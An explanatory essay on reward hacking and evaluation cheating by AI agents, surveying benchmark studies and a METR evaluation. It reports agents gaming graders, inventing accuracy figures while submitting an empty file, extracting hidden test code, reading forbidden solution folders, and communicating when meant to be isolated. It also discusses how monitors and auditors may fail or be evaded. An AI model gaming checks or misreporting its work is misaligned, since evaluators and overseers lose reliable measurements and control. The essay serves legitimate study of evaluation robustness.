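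In one run, an agent had to train a prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions and worked out that the script never opened the trained model. Having found this gap by reading code rather than by chance, the agent made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty file.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero used exploits in 13.9 per cent of its evaluations, compared with 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training. V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning. The gap is too large to be chance and appeared in all four families of tasks. But all of the two models' later training differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

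The gap also doesn't show that better agents exploit more. R1-Zero completed 81.2 per cent of tasks and V3 completed 77.8 per cent, a small difference compared with the 23-fold difference in exploits. The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 88.5 per cent and used no exploits on the standard tasks. OpenAI's o3 was almost as successful but used exploits 11.8 per cent of the time.

Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, which required more honest work but had the same shortcuts. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, to 1.2 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 22.3 per cent for R1-Zero. This suggests that agents take shortcuts more often when honest work is hard for them. A stronger agent might exploit less on a given task because it can do the work honestly.

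Exploit rates also rose when Thaman linked tasks into longer chains, with a jump at five steps. But the fifth step is the first one that agents can't check for themselves. That may explain the jump, so it doesn't show that better planners exploit more.

Thaman then hardened the environment by restricting the agents' access to files, protecting the scoring code, enforcing strict output formats, checking each step and randomizing intermediate results. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while task success barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. Simple repairs can work well against existing agents. But the test used the same models before and after, and nobody trained a model against the hardened version. Thaman expects hardening to help less as models find subtler exploits.

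### Why there is no simple effect of scale

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that exploitation escalates as models become more capable. In their account, models first exploit surface features, for example by writing longer answers, then fabricate reasoning, then manipulate the judge, and finally tamper with tests and tools. This sequence is a way of organizing the literature, and no experiment has followed models through all four steps.

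In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) are more cautious. They decline to infer a general effect of scale from exploit rates across models, because models also differ in training, prompts and architecture, and studies use different tasks. They treat the DeepSeek pair as suggestive evidence about one model family, and ask anyone who quotes the ratio of the two rates to quote the rates as well.

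*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) supports this caution with a comparison of four recent models on two existing tests of cheating in programming tasks. The models cheated on 78 to 100 per cent of tasks in the first test and at most 2 per cent in the second. GLM-5.2 cheated the most of the four on the paper's own benchmark but the least on the first test. How often a model cheats therefore depends heavily on which exploits a test offers.

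### A score that the builders could not fix

Builders can detect exploitation and still fail to get the measurement they wanted. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

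METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

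| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

Evaluators can't determine how well a model would have done honestly just by choosing a rule for scoring its cheating. Suppose a model honestly passes 6 of 20 long tasks, honestly fails 4 and cheats on 10. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if evaluators discard the cheating attempts, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. Without cheating, it might have passed anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent of the tasks, depending on how many of those ten it could have solved.

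METR considers none of its three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The checks showed that the score was unreliable but did not produce a reliable replacement. Any cheating that METR missed would also count as honest success in all three figures.

This was one evaluation of one model, so it can't show how cheating changes with capability. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

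### Finding a flaw and using it

An AI agent has to find a flaw before it can exploit it, but it may not exploit every flaw it finds. Suppose model A finds 90 per cent of the flaws in an environment but exploits only 10 per cent of those, while model B finds 20 per cent and exploits 60 per cent of those. B then exploits 12 per cent of all the flaws and A exploits 9 per cent, even though A is much better at finding them.

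Sims's evolutionary program kept whatever scored well, so restraint played no part in which flaws it exploited. Training and instructions can make a language model leave alone a flaw it could exploit. A language model's exploit rate therefore depends on both its ability and its restraint, and a low rate may be weak evidence that the environment is sound.

Researchers can measure agents' use of flaws by planting one that is easy to find. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents three kinds of prediction task, each with an optional shortcut that raised the score on a public test set but not on a hidden one. In one kind, data from the same devices appeared in both the training set and the public test set. An agent could look up a device's earlier results instead of learning a general rule, but this would not help with the new devices in the hidden set.

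On average, two AI judges classified 57.1 per cent of the runs as reward hacking, with rates ranging from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Because the researchers planted the shortcuts, these rates mainly measure how often agents used a flaw, not how well they could find one its builders had missed. For six of the seven agents, all but Kimi K2.5, at least 88 per cent of the hacking runs showed that the agent had recognised the problem, for instance by naming the shortcut. Kimi K2.5's low hacking rate came partly from runs in which it logged no experiments.

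Explicitly telling the agents not to use such shortcuts cut the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3.

Roth and colleagues also planted flaws by putting the solution and tests for each of 89 programming tasks in a folder that the agent could open, and they recorded every access. GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5 per cent of runs without a warning, in 15.9 per cent after a general request to avoid hacks, and in none after an instruction not to access solutions or tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 16.3 per cent of runs even when the prompt told it not to read that folder. Designers can't name an unknown flaw in a prompt, so they can only make the general request to avoid hacks.

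Restraint may also disappear if developers train a model in the flawed environment. Reinforcement learning favours using a profitable flaw, because an agent that leaves it alone earns less reward. The DeepSeek comparison fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

### What builders have on their side

Builders can supplement their own abilities with an AI auditor as capable as the searcher, as the BenchJack study did. They can give the auditor the source code and the correct answers, which the searcher may never see. They can also inspect the runs afterwards and repair any flaw the searcher used.

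Inspectors have a considerable advantage when a searcher repeats an exploit, because they need to recognise it only once. If an inspector notices the exploit in one run out of ten on average, and each inspection is independent, the chance of catching it at least once in 50 runs is 99.5 per cent.

Some inspections are accurate. Thaman manually checked 50 runs that the automatic rules had flagged as exploits and 50 that they hadn't. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. Reading the models' written reasoning was less reliable. Among models that showed their reasoning, 72 per cent of exploits came with an explicit justification, so an inspector relying on these explanations would have missed the rest.

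Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They reported results for three such detectors on five tasks, scoring each by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, although each did much better on others. Pan and colleagues also warned that if developers used a detector in training, the policy would learn to exploit the detector's errors.

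METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, since this suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse behaviour. But it would worry if future models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection instead of behaving better.

### Every flaw or only one

Sceptics answer that an auditor has to find every profitable flaw, because a searcher needs only one. Ulurmak and Kurban make a similar point about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

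Suppose an environment has 20 profitable flaws and the auditor has a 95 per cent chance of finding each. The auditor then has a 36 per cent chance of finding all 20. If a searcher has a 50 per cent chance of finding each flaw, it has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one that the auditor missed. A searcher that finds every flaw has a 64 per cent chance.

These figures assume that the auditor and the searcher miss flaws independently. If they tend to miss the same flaws, the searcher gains much less from the auditor's mistakes. The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest when the searcher is more capable than the auditor, works for longer or uses a different method.

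A developer's newest and most capable model may have no equally strong auditor except itself, in which case the developer depends on it to report what it finds. In one of Roth and colleagues' runs, Claude Opus 5 read the planted tests, used them, and disclosed this in its final report, but another model, or the same model in another run, might not disclose it.

Auditors can also block many flaws at once without finding each one. Thaman's restrictions on file access closed every shortcut that depended on those files, including any that nobody had listed. Verified software can similarly remove whole classes of flaws. But such a defence works only if the barrier actually holds. After the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents OpenAI had meant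 to isolate from one another had been communicating.

### An experiment that would decide it

Pan and colleagues varied the searcher's strength but had no auditor, while the BenchJack study used one system as both auditor and searcher. A direct test would keep the environment and the auditor fixed and change only the searcher.

Researchers could start with 100 environments in which they can also measure true performance, for example with hidden data or a physical robot. An auditor with a fixed budget would look for flaws and repair them. The researchers would then freeze the environments, run increasingly strong searchers, and measure the gap between each searcher's score in the environment and its true performance.

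The researchers would vary one kind of strength at a time to separate the effects of the three. They could give the same model 10, 1,000 or 100,000 attempts, let it plan for longer, or show it the environment's source code. They could then compare models of different sizes that had received the same training. They would also tell some searchers to look for flaws and give others only the ordinary task, to separate finding a flaw from using it.

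The researchers could test this without waiting for a searcher stronger than today's best auditors, by using an older model as the auditor and a current one as the searcher. If the gap stayed near zero after the searcher overtook the auditor, that would be good evidence that checks can hold against a searcher stronger than their builders. If the gap opened as soon as that happened, developers would need to repeat the audit with every stronger model.

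The gap might also appear suddenly at some higher level of ability, as the drop in true reward did in Pan's traffic tasks. If the strongest searcher exploited none of the 100 environments, the researchers could be 95 per cent confident that it would exploit fewer than about 3 per cent of similar ones. They couldn't assume the same of a stronger searcher.
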